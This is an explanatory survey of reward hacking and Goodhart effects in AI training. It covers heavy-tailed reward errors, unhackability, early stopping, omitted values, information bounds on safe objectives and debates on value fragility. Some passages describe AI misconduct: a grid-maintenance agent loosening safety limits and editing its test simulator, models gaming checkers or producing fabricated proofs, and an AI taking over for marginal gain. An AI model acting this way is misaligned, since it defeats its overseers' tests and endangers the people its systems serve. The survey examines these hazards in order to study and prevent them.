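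An extreme learned score may come from an extremely good plan or from an extremely large error. Suppose intended scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent and follow the same curve, a plan's expected intended score is half its learned score, so it is 5 for a learned score of 10 and 10 for a learned score of 20. Choosing plans with higher learned scores therefore keeps raising the expected intended score.

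Suppose instead that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 plans, while an intended score above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. Nearly all very high learned scores are therefore due to error. Among plans with learned scores above 100, the average intended score is only about 0.03.

Errors of this second kind have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that if errors are independent of intended scores and have a much heavier tail, ever stricter selection brings the average intended score back to that of a randomly chosen plan. If the errors instead have a sufficiently light tail and intended scores have no upper limit, the average intended score rises without limit.

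El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied intended scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With errors from an exponential distribution, stricter selection helps up to a point and then makes no further difference. With errors from a power law, like 1/x³ above, it helps at first and then does harm, until the average intended score is back where it started. They estimate that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, this harm can begin once selection is stricter than the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent needs a correlation of 0.99995.

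These limits are less severe if intended scores also have heavy tails. In one such case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the decline began only when selection was stricter than about one in four million. If the error has a thinner tail than the intended scores, selection keeps working however strict it gets.

A return to the average is a fairly mild failure, because an AI whose behaviour was tolerable on average before optimisation is still tolerable on average afterwards. But this depends on errors being independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which errors have zero mean and the same small variance at every level of quality, but the worst plans have the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection becomes stricter, it favours the worst plans, and the average intended score of the selected plans falls without limit.

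El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect, but its correlation with users' real satisfaction was still 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on this measure gave a real satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an algorithm that changes its users can invalidate tests on past data.

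Developers who use RLHF usually try to limit such errors by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not work if the learned reward has a heavy tail. With the 1/x³ errors, the original model produces an answer whose error exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A model that does so once in 100,000 answers gains at least 10 in average learned reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. In general, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high learned reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet does no better than the original model by the intended function.

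Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot answers with small open reward models, and by running an automated search for strings with very high rewards. The results mostly pointed to light tails. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, further optimisation should keep helping, but an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that too much optimisation against a reward model made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice the errors are not independent of quality.

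Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence between the error and the intended score can matter. Let intended scores follow the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error be zero except for plans scoring between −1 and 1, where it has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every intended score. Yet almost every plan with a very high learned score is a mediocre one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average intended score tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. The limit is actually 1, because plans near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to reach a high learned score. With either limit, the average intended score does not keep growing as selection gets stricter.

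Capping the learned reward removes the heavy tail by preventing extreme scores. But a cap can also introduce error, for example by making a trading system treat a ruinous loss the same as a large one.

### Rankings that never conflict

A designer might not need accurate scores if raising the learned score never lowered the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

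V(π; R₁) < V(π′; R₁) and V(π; R₂) > V(π′; R₂).

The learned and intended reward functions are hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If they are unhackable, switching to a policy that is better under one function is never worse under the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which people value equally when clean. A learned function that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. One that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

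If the robot can also clean rooms with some probability, even that function becomes hackable. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time. Its learned score is 0.9 and its intended score is 1.9. If it stops cleaning the kitchen so that it can always clean the attic, its learned score rises by 0.1 and its intended score falls by 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the AI can slightly change its action probabilities in any direction and stay inside. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same score, they must rank all the policies identically. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as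 possible on the learned function, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

When the set of policies is finite, some reward functions are unhackable without being equivalent to the intended one. Suppose people rank plan A above B above C. A function that ranks A first and ties B with C differs from theirs but never contradicts it. Skalse and colleagues prove that such functions exist in general by gradually changing the intended function towards one that contradicts it, and stopping when two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The paper also shows that on rich sets of policies, an AI with the right reward function but a slightly wrong model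 of the world can rank policies in the wrong order, unless the error makes no difference to the ranking.

The finite case helps less than it seems when there is a class of candidates, because one learned function has to be unhackable against all of them. If two candidates disagree about which of two plans is better, the learned function must give both plans the same score. In the four-plan example, R1 prefers modest change to leaving things as they are, and R4 prefers the reverse. R1 and R2 disagree about whether each drastic plan is better than leaving things as they are. A function that is unhackable against all four candidates must therefore score every plan equally, and an AI that maximises it might choose any of them.

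On rich sets of policies, any class containing two non-trivial functions that rank policies differently has a hackable pair. This rules out a guarantee that progress on the learned function is always progress on the intended one, but a tolerable outcome doesn't require that guarantee. Two functions that differ by at most 0.001 on every policy may be hackable, yet the best policy for one scores within 0.002 of the best possible on the other. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict, partly because it counts policies that training would probably never find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

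Other definitions are based on the results of optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), under which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy scores lower than a reference policy on the intended reward function.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking to language models that train on tasks with an automatic checker. By this definition, a model is hacking the checker only if acceptance rises while correct answers fall. Suppose a checker accepts 55 of a model's 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and after more training accepts 80 out of 100, 20 of them wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong has risen from 9 to 25 per cent, but the model is not hacking the checker, because correct answers have also risen, from 50 to 60.

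### Knowing when to stop

Rankings conflict for a geometric reason, and the same geometry leads to a guarantee. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point given by its visit counts. With finitely many states and actions, these points fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function has a direction and a size in this space, and a policy's score is how far it lies in that direction, multiplied by the size.

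A walker in a fenced field wants to go as far east as possible, but their compass points north-east. Following the compass takes them east at first. Then they reach a fence that runs mostly north and slightly west. Walking along it still takes them further north-east, because they move north more than west, but each step now takes them back west.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why the intended score often rises and then falls during training. Each time the optimiser reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the intended goal. The turns get sharper as optimisation continues, which makes this more likely.

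A designer who knows that the learned and intended directions differ by an angle of at most θ can stop in time. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the learned direction. If φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, the step moves away from some reward function that might be the intended one. The optimiser should therefore stop as soon as

(gain in learned score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the learned reward function).

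In the example, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71 for a learned function of size 1. Walking north-east gains 1 per unit of distance, so the walker continues. If the fence runs two steps north for every step west, following it gains only 0.32, so the walker stops at the fence.

Every step before the stopping point keeps or raises the score under every reward function within the angle θ. If the starting policy is tolerable under all of these functions, the final policy is therefore guaranteed to be tolerable under them too. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that, if the gain in learned reward per unit of distance keeps falling, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case score of any policy on the optimiser's path.

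Experiments tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, a cliff and randomly generated environments. Blending randomly chosen pairs of reward functions produced learned functions at various distances from the intended one. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs, the intended score rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

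If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule fails and the result can be as bad as having no rule. In these tests the researchers chose both functions, so they could calculate the angle. When a reward function is learned from people, someone has to estimate the angle, and data that don't determine R* don't determine the angle either. The method also needs each policy's visit counts, which take a lot of computation to approximate in large environments.

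### Leaving out something people value

A learned reward function may omit some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the AI's reward function covers only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the AI can always trade what remains of it for more of something it values.

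Their example is a platform that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities cannot sum to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. The total value is 16. An AI that maximises only revenue and engagement might first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. But it will end with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

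The loss in that example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an AI with an incomplete reward function eventually pushes human value below any level one chooses, under two conditions:

- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for instance, if people care less and less about further gains in each attribute relative to their cost. It does not matter how the AI optimises or which attributes the designers included.

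A case with two attributes, a and b, shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose a + b cannot exceed 0, and people value the result at 2 − e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, where e is now the constant 2.718. Both attributes start at 0, which gives a value of 0. An AI that maximizes only a will push b as low as possible to make room for a. If b can fall only to −1, the final value is −1.1. If b can fall to −5, the final value is −146, and if it can fall to −10, about −22,000. Laws or physical limits that keep omitted attributes from falling too far could therefore make a tolerable outcome possible even with an incomplete reward function.

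The result also depends on the learned reward function leaving out a term completely. If the AI in this example gives the term for b just 1 per cent of its proper weight, it stops at a = 2.3 and b = −2.3, where the value is −8.1, no matter how low b could go. The loss is therefore limited.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the AI to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that raising the others can only do good, but this requires the AI to know what the designers left out. The second is for people to keep revising the reward function to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Each stage improves on the last if the AI changes the world slowly between revisions and never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

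### Does limited evaluation make hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that omission is unavoidable. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Their argument assumes that quality has several dimensions, that any evaluation covers fewer, that the AI responds to evaluation, and that its effort is limited.

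In their model, the AI's behaviour is partly driven by the evaluation and partly by what people want. A number λ between 0 and 1 is the weight of the evaluation. If people give quality i the weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the AI acts as if its weight were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, if the evaluation covers the quality;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ, if it does not.

The AI therefore puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, and the result is worse than it could be. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural consequence of limited evaluation, whichever training method developers use.

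However, hacking follows in Wang and Huang's model because the evaluation gives some valued qualities no weight at all, which is a stronger assumption than the evaluation having fewer dimensions than quality does. Suppose people value accuracy twice as much as clarity. Scoring an AI by 2 × accuracy + clarity reduces two dimensions to one, which satisfies the second assumption, yet an AI that maximises this score does exactly what people want. Wang and Huang object that a single score discards most of the information about quality, but the AI does not need to recover each quality from the score to know which changes are improvements.

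*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents a similar idea as a hypothesis. It proposes that evaluators compress many features into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same reward, and that training then pushes models towards whichever is easier to produce. This harms people when the score ignores a difference they care about.

Wang and Huang's result also doesn't show how large the loss is. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one and weights it correctly. The AI then loses about 0.1 per cent of the best possible value if λ is 0.1, and about 23 per cent if λ is 0.9. No quality in the model can fall below zero, so the AI may neglect something but can't do active harm. The result is about regret, and an AI with some regret may still be tolerable.

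Wang and Huang argue that the problem worsens as AIs use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. This assumes that many interactions need separate checks, but one test of the final result, such as whether a program works, may cover many of them. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out, but they report no such experiment.

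## Does great capability make almost every candidate catastrophic?

In Wang and Huang's model, an AI can be flawed but tolerable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund and colleagues, March 2026), however, argues that once an AI is capable enough, maximising almost any fixed objective that people could realistically give it leads to catastrophe.

The claim concerns consequentialist objectives, which are reward functions that score only the outcome of an AI's actions. Rewarding an AI for imitating people is not consequentialist, because it scores the actions themselves. A designer can use a consequentialist objective to reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the AI is then free to use any method.

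### Two reference points

A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, doing no good or harm. Marklund and colleagues call such behaviour an uninformed policy, because it contains no information about the world or what people want. The *contemporary value* is the best average score that any uninformed policy can reach under the intended reward function. It is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

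A superintelligent robot could have a random reward function, such as an untrained network that scores camera images. It would do all it could to produce high-scoring images, and a world full of them might look nothing like ours. The *primordial value* is the best average score, under the intended function, that an expert optimiser can reach using a reward function with no information about the world or what people want.

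Rewards in this model run from −1 to 1. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where most outcomes are worth almost nothing, so the primordial value is close to 0, and the contemporary value is far higher. They call performance below a threshold V† catastrophic. The threshold can be anywhere from the primordial value plus half a standard deviation up to the contemporary value. If the contemporary value is 0.6, for example, a designer might set V† at 0.5. The argument does not depend on the AI being hostile, although an AI that tried to minimise the intended reward would do even worse than the primordial value.

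Their main example is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get even one code change accepted. But suppose it is very capable, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it edits the simulator. Its record looks excellent, but there is now a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could rule out both tricks once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

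### How much information a safe objective needs

The AI in the model is a settled one. It forms R̂ from information that the designer conveys once, before the AI learns exactly how the world works. The main theorem gives a minimum for I(R*; R̂), the number of bits of information that R̂ contains about R*. If the average intended score is at least V†, then

I(R*; R̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v).

Here p is the best attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an AI that knows the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds that might turn out to be real, and p is the largest attainability of any outcome. The number v is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

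D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe, that one in 1,000 is safe, and that knowing whether one outcome is safe tells you nothing about the others. Picking out a safe outcome then takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits. But the AI may be unable to reach that outcome, so the designer also needs safe fallbacks. If each outcome is reachable with a probability of one in a million, an AI that works down its ranking from the top will pass about a million entries before it finds one it can reach. The designer therefore has to make sure that roughly the first million entries are safe, which takes about 10 million bits at 10 bits each. If the AI can't reach any of the entries the designer has checked, the next outcome it can reach is no better than a random one, and 999 in 1,000 of those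 are unsafe.

The general proof uses the same argument with averages. Marklund and colleagues first replace R̂ with the best estimate of R* based on it, which adds no information and cannot lower the AI's score. No outcome can occur more than a fraction p of the time, so the AI's average score cannot exceed the average true reward of the top 1/p entries in the ranking. Making an entry better than a random outcome requires information, and because the rewards are independent, the amounts add up. Reaching a given average takes the least information when all the entries are equally good, and that requires at least D for each of the 1/p entries.

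If the best attainability is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and v is 0.01, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

The bound is therefore about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, about as much plain text as a short novel. Letting the length of the designer's message vary could save only about 23 bits on average. A person's choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so designers who relied only on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million. Banerjee and colleagues trained their reward models on about 50,000.

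The bound concerns an average, so falling a little short of it does not make every outcome catastrophic. With 1 million bits instead of 2.3 million, the same formula allows an average score of up to 0.28. If every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, the AI could reach a good one 28 per cent of the time. With 100,000 bits, the limit is about 6.6 per cent. So the theorem supports the claim that almost every candidate is catastrophic only when the information falls far short of the bound.

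The next table gives the bound for other values, with the threshold still at 0.5.

| Best attainability | v = 0.01 | v = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 291 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

The bound becomes 1,000 times larger if outcomes are 1,000 times harder to attain, but less than four times larger if v is 10,000 times smaller, which means good outcomes are much rarer.

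### Where the terabytes come from

The figures in the paper's coding example are far larger. An outcome there is a complete record of the future prompts, data and logs that the AI will see. Marklund and colleagues say that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these records as fallbacks. They conclude that a safe reward function would take millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply. A million terabytes is more than three trillion times the 291 kilobytes above, although both figures assume about a million outcomes.

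The difference lies in D, the amount of information each entry requires. According to the paper, D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a *safe* outcome, which can be much smaller than the number needed to describe an outcome in full. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough to pick out a safe one, however long the records were. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, v would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The example therefore depends on safe records being extraordinarily rare.

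They might be that rare if every string of a few terabytes counts as a possible record, because nearly all such strings are gibberish. But a designer can exclude gibberish with a short rule rather than one string at a time. The theorem doesn't account for short rules, because it assumes that people's opinion of one outcome gives no clue to their opinion of any other.

### One judgement for many outcomes

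Adding irrelevant detail to the records shows how much this assumption matters. If an AI could bring about any outcome it chose, p would be 1 and, with v at 0.01, the bound would be 2.3 bits. Suppose each record also included the results of 40 coin tosses that the AI could not influence. The AI could then bring about any particular record with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and the bound would rise to about 320 gigabytes. It would rise even though people would not care how the coins landed, because the theorem gives every sequence of tosses its own independent reward.

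Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to allow some generalisation. They divide the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards for different groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the best attainability of a group, meaning the chance that a well-informed AI could reach an outcome in it. If all the records that differ only in the coin tosses form one group, the bound falls back to 2.3 bits.

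They doubt that generalisation would help much with the coding agent, arguing that similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the world involves no chance, and an AI that can reach one member of a group of similar outcomes can reach them all. The group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound does not change.

That step is weaker than the theorem. Suppose the AI can reach each of 1,000 outcomes in one world out of a million. If in every world it can reach either all of them or none, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is reachable independently of the others, the AI can reach at least one in about one world in 1,000, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. All or none is a reasonable guess for nearly identical records, but a poor one for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which a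 capable AI could probably reach in some way in nearly every world. If people valued everything in such a group equally and the AI could reach it in 90 per cent of worlds, the bound would be 2.6 bits.

However, people do not value everything in such a group equally. A power grid with loosened safety limits also supplies electricity for a while. Real preferences lie somewhere between complete independence and a few broad categories, and Marklund and colleagues leave the cases in between to future work. Reward learning does show that the rewards of different outcomes are related. The system that Christiano and colleagues built could learn a task from a few hours of human comparisons only because a reward function fitted to some clips also predicted people's choices between others. But those clips came from small simulated worlds, and nobody knows how well such regularities hold in futures that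 no person has judged.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the AI could bring about. People mostly want things that their world can supply, such as food and company, so a guess about their wants may also be a guess about what is attainable. The designer could then need to provide fewer fallbacks.

### An AI that does not maximise, or whose objective can change

The AI in the theorem knows the world perfectly and always picks the highest-scoring policy. Its capability combines skill at searching with the power to act. An AI that searches better is more likely to find the strange outcomes that R̂ overrates, while an AI that can do more makes every outcome more attainable, which lowers the bound. An all-powerful AI would not need a list of fallbacks, since the designer could describe one good outcome and the AI would produce it. The danger arises when the AI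 is excellent at finding the best option under R̂ but the designer cannot foresee the options.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with the right limit on optimisation, an AI can beat the contemporary value even with very little information about R*. Most current systems are not full maximisers. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy them with frozen parameters, so the deployed system does not explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would behave as though it were maximising something. Their results cover any objective that companies' current training methods produce, but predict a catastrophe only if a system maximises that objective.

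The restriction to outcomes also excludes an obvious safe objective, doing nothing, which secures the contemporary value and is easy to describe. A reward function that scores only the state of the world cannot pick out inaction, because a clever scheme might lead to the same state. If the outcome included a record of the AI's own actions, "the AI did nothing" would be a group that the AI could reach with certainty, and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The resulting AI would be safe and tolerable, though useless.

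The size of the bound also depends on the designer having to instruct the AI before it finds out which outcomes it can reach. Suppose that in the toy case the AI finds this out first, then shows the designer its reachable outcomes one at a time. One in 1,000 is safe, so the designer would say yes or no to about 1,000 outcomes, which takes about 1,000 bits instead of 10 million. Marklund and colleagues accordingly suggest that the AI keep updating its objective from human feedback. The designer would still have to recognise a safe outcome, and the grid with the edited simulator would have looked safe.

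### What counts as a small mistake

The theorem makes precise an older argument that human value is fragile. In the January 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky imagined minds that had nearly all human values but lacked one. A mind with no sense of boredom might replay a single, perfectly tuned experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted the right feelings but did not care whether they matched reality would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. He claimed that more than one such loss would be fatal, though not that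 every one would be. In another post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose individual loss would destroy most of the future's expected worth. He added that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those three.

He also argued that a lost value would not return, because a mind without it would have no reason to restore it. The human dislike of repetition, he wrote, is one particular product of evolution, and most possible optimisers would explore only until they had found a good option and then repeat it.

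Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that any small error in describing what is good would mean losing everything. (The AXRP podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) covers her wider work on weak points in arguments that AI could be catastrophic.) One of her objections, which the essayist Joe Carlsmith repeats in *An even deeper atheism*, is that Yudkowsky's imagined minds differ from people in very specific ways. A mind with no boredom at all, for example, doesn't show what would happen if a mind had slightly too little of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this distinction between removing a value and underweighting it, since leaving an attribute out of the reward function could be ruinous, while giving it 1 per cent of its proper weight led to a limited loss.

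Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value an AI created from it would fall rapidly.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied to Grace that "a small distance" has no fixed meaning. Two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and nobody knows how to write down the human sense of closeness. Some earlier results in reward learning support his point. The sensible and reversed readings of Ana's coffee drinking are close in program length, and the railway AI that crashes the trains agrees with people about most states.

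Under one measure of distance, though, value is provably not fragile. If the learned reward function's error is small on every policy, the AI's regret is limited however hard it optimises. The argument between Yudkowsky and Grace is therefore partly about whether training makes the error small on every policy or only on average.

### Slightly different values, optimised hard

The best formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith knows of is a form of Goodhart's law. Two reward functions may agree closely over the options that people usually consider, but not over the much larger space that a strong optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong function then scores no better on the right one than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this in which the two functions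 agree on the outcomes the designer has specified and only by chance everywhere else. Carlsmith points out that the general argument still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

Elsewhere, Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to conflate as "fragility". The core claim is that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises intensely will be worth little to the other. Another is that agents who start out slightly different would end up with different values after careful reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, many different people might converge on the same values if they thought for long enough, even if any two sets of values that still differed would lead to radically different futures.

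The core claim is false for some pairs of values. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied by an AI that makes as many as possible. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips or rocks. A pair of goals can also become much less fragile if each includes even a modest concern for what the other party wants. Carlsmith suspects that the constant use of paperclips as an example biases the discussion, because paperclips are very far from anything people value. If an AI tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but understood those words slightly oddly, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimise before its behaviour became unrecognisable.

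The general argument also applies to people, as Carlsmith's essay observes, which its supporters may not want. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions, but at the extreme one group seeks universal bliss and the other an empty universe. Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that each person should trust only their own values, and only as they are at this moment. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, either people's values are closer than they look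 or small differences matter less than the argument implies, and either would affect how precisely an AI's values would have to match its designers'.

Whether an AI would seize power also depends less on fragility than many people assume. Carlsmith argues that an AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a world that people run, and still take over for the last 1 per cent if doing so were easy and safe enough. Fragility matters more when a takeover would be hard and risky. If the AI's values and people's values are fragile with respect to each other, a world that people optimise is nearly worthless to the AI, so it has more reason to take the risk.

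Grace considers a future in which AI systems gradually become a larger part of how the world works, while people can still modify and replace them. She thinks the outcome then depends on how strongly errors in the AIs' goals push the world away from good futures, compared with how strongly people can push back. Errors that would be fatal in an AI with permanent control may be tolerable in one that people can replace next year. Yudkowsky's argument is about the goals that finally steer the future, so he and Grace can agree about those goals and still disagree about how much a mistake today would matter.

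### Values that guide the search

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, rejects the other arguments' shared premise that an agent treats its values as a score to push as high as possible. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), he describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when they are hungry. If they lost one of these, such as salivating when they hear the word, they would still value candy about as much. Two students may care about school for slightly different reasons, one more for grades and the other more for learning, and both will probably do well.

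On this view, an agent's values don't have to survive extreme optimisation, because nothing in the agent searches for the input that activates them most strongly. Turner contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about getting a good evaluation from her. As he gets cleverer, he will find ways to earn it without doing the work, so her judgement would have to be reliable for every plan he could imagine. The other cares about working hard, so he has no reason to look for plans that would fool her or himself.

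Turner then applies this to an AI that values diamonds and can think about its own thinking. Such an AI might consider simulating a hostile superintelligence, which could trick it into believing that some plan would make a great many diamonds. The AI can predict that running the simulation would lead to fewer real diamonds than improving its manufacturing methods, so it doesn't run it. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but it doesn't search for the plan it overrates most. In Turner's rough sketch, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five modifications at a time, and adopts the first one it expects to yield more diamonds.

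The sketch does not remove the problem completely. The agent still compares plans by estimating how many diamonds they would produce, and it keeps changing its plan as long as the estimate rises. If it ran for long enough, it could move towards plans whose output it overestimates. Turner relies on the agent's foresight to keep it away from the worst of these errors.

Even if that foresight works, it protects the AI's own values without making them match its designers'. Suppose the designers want diamonds for jewellery, and the AI has come to value diamond in any form. It would never trick itself with fake diamonds, but it might produce mountains of diamond dust. Turner accepts that a superintelligence would be deadly if it cared mainly about something irrelevant to people and optimised the whole future for it, but he disputes that an AI's values must match people's perfectly. Marklund and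 colleagues' theorem does not cover his agent, because the agent does not pick the policy with the highest score under a fixed function. He agrees that an agent that did so would exploit the function's errors.

Turner also imagines Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objecting that getting smarter means considering more options, which would bring the danger back. Turner replies that an AI that cares about diamonds will not want to become smart in a way that makes it deceive itself, so it will choose improvements that avoid this.

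A commenter under the essay thinks the protection is temporary. People notice their dispositions, work out what they seem to be for, and then pursue that aim deliberately, even in situations that would never have triggered the dispositions. A hard-working child sent to live on a tropical island can decide that working hard is his goal and plan around the distractions. The commenter argues that a superintelligence would carry this process through to the end and merge its dispositions into a single explicit goal, which might look nothing like them. A kind person who tries to make their values consistent might likewise end up as a ruthless utilitarian. The AI would then have a function to maximise, so errors in that function would matter again.

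Another commenter replied that this rarely happens to people. Children who start out wanting to be good friends and not to kill anyone seldom drop those values when they grow up and study philosophy, because their existing values steer them away from that. The first commenter accepts that no human has ever finished merging their values into one goal, but still expects a superintelligence to do it.

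## Can the AI plan for the worst reward function in the class?

Unlike a settled AI, an uncertain AI can choose a policy by how it scores under every candidate reward function in the class. The most cautious way to do this is worst-case planning, or maximin, which chooses the policy whose lowest score across the class is highest. If worst-case planning can't find a policy that is tolerable under every candidate, no other rule can, because no policy has a higher lowest score.

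### Three rules for four plans

In the four-plan example, the AI could pick the plan with the best average over the candidates, plan for the worst candidate, or keep its largest regret as small as possible (minimax regret). The table shows what each rule compares.

| Plan | Average score, R1 to R4 | Lowest score, R1 to R3 | Lowest score, R1 to R4 | Largest regret, R1 to R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
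| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Modest change | 2 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| Drastic plan A | 3.5 | −5 | −5 | 15 |
| Drastic plan B | −2.5 | −20 | −20 | 30 |

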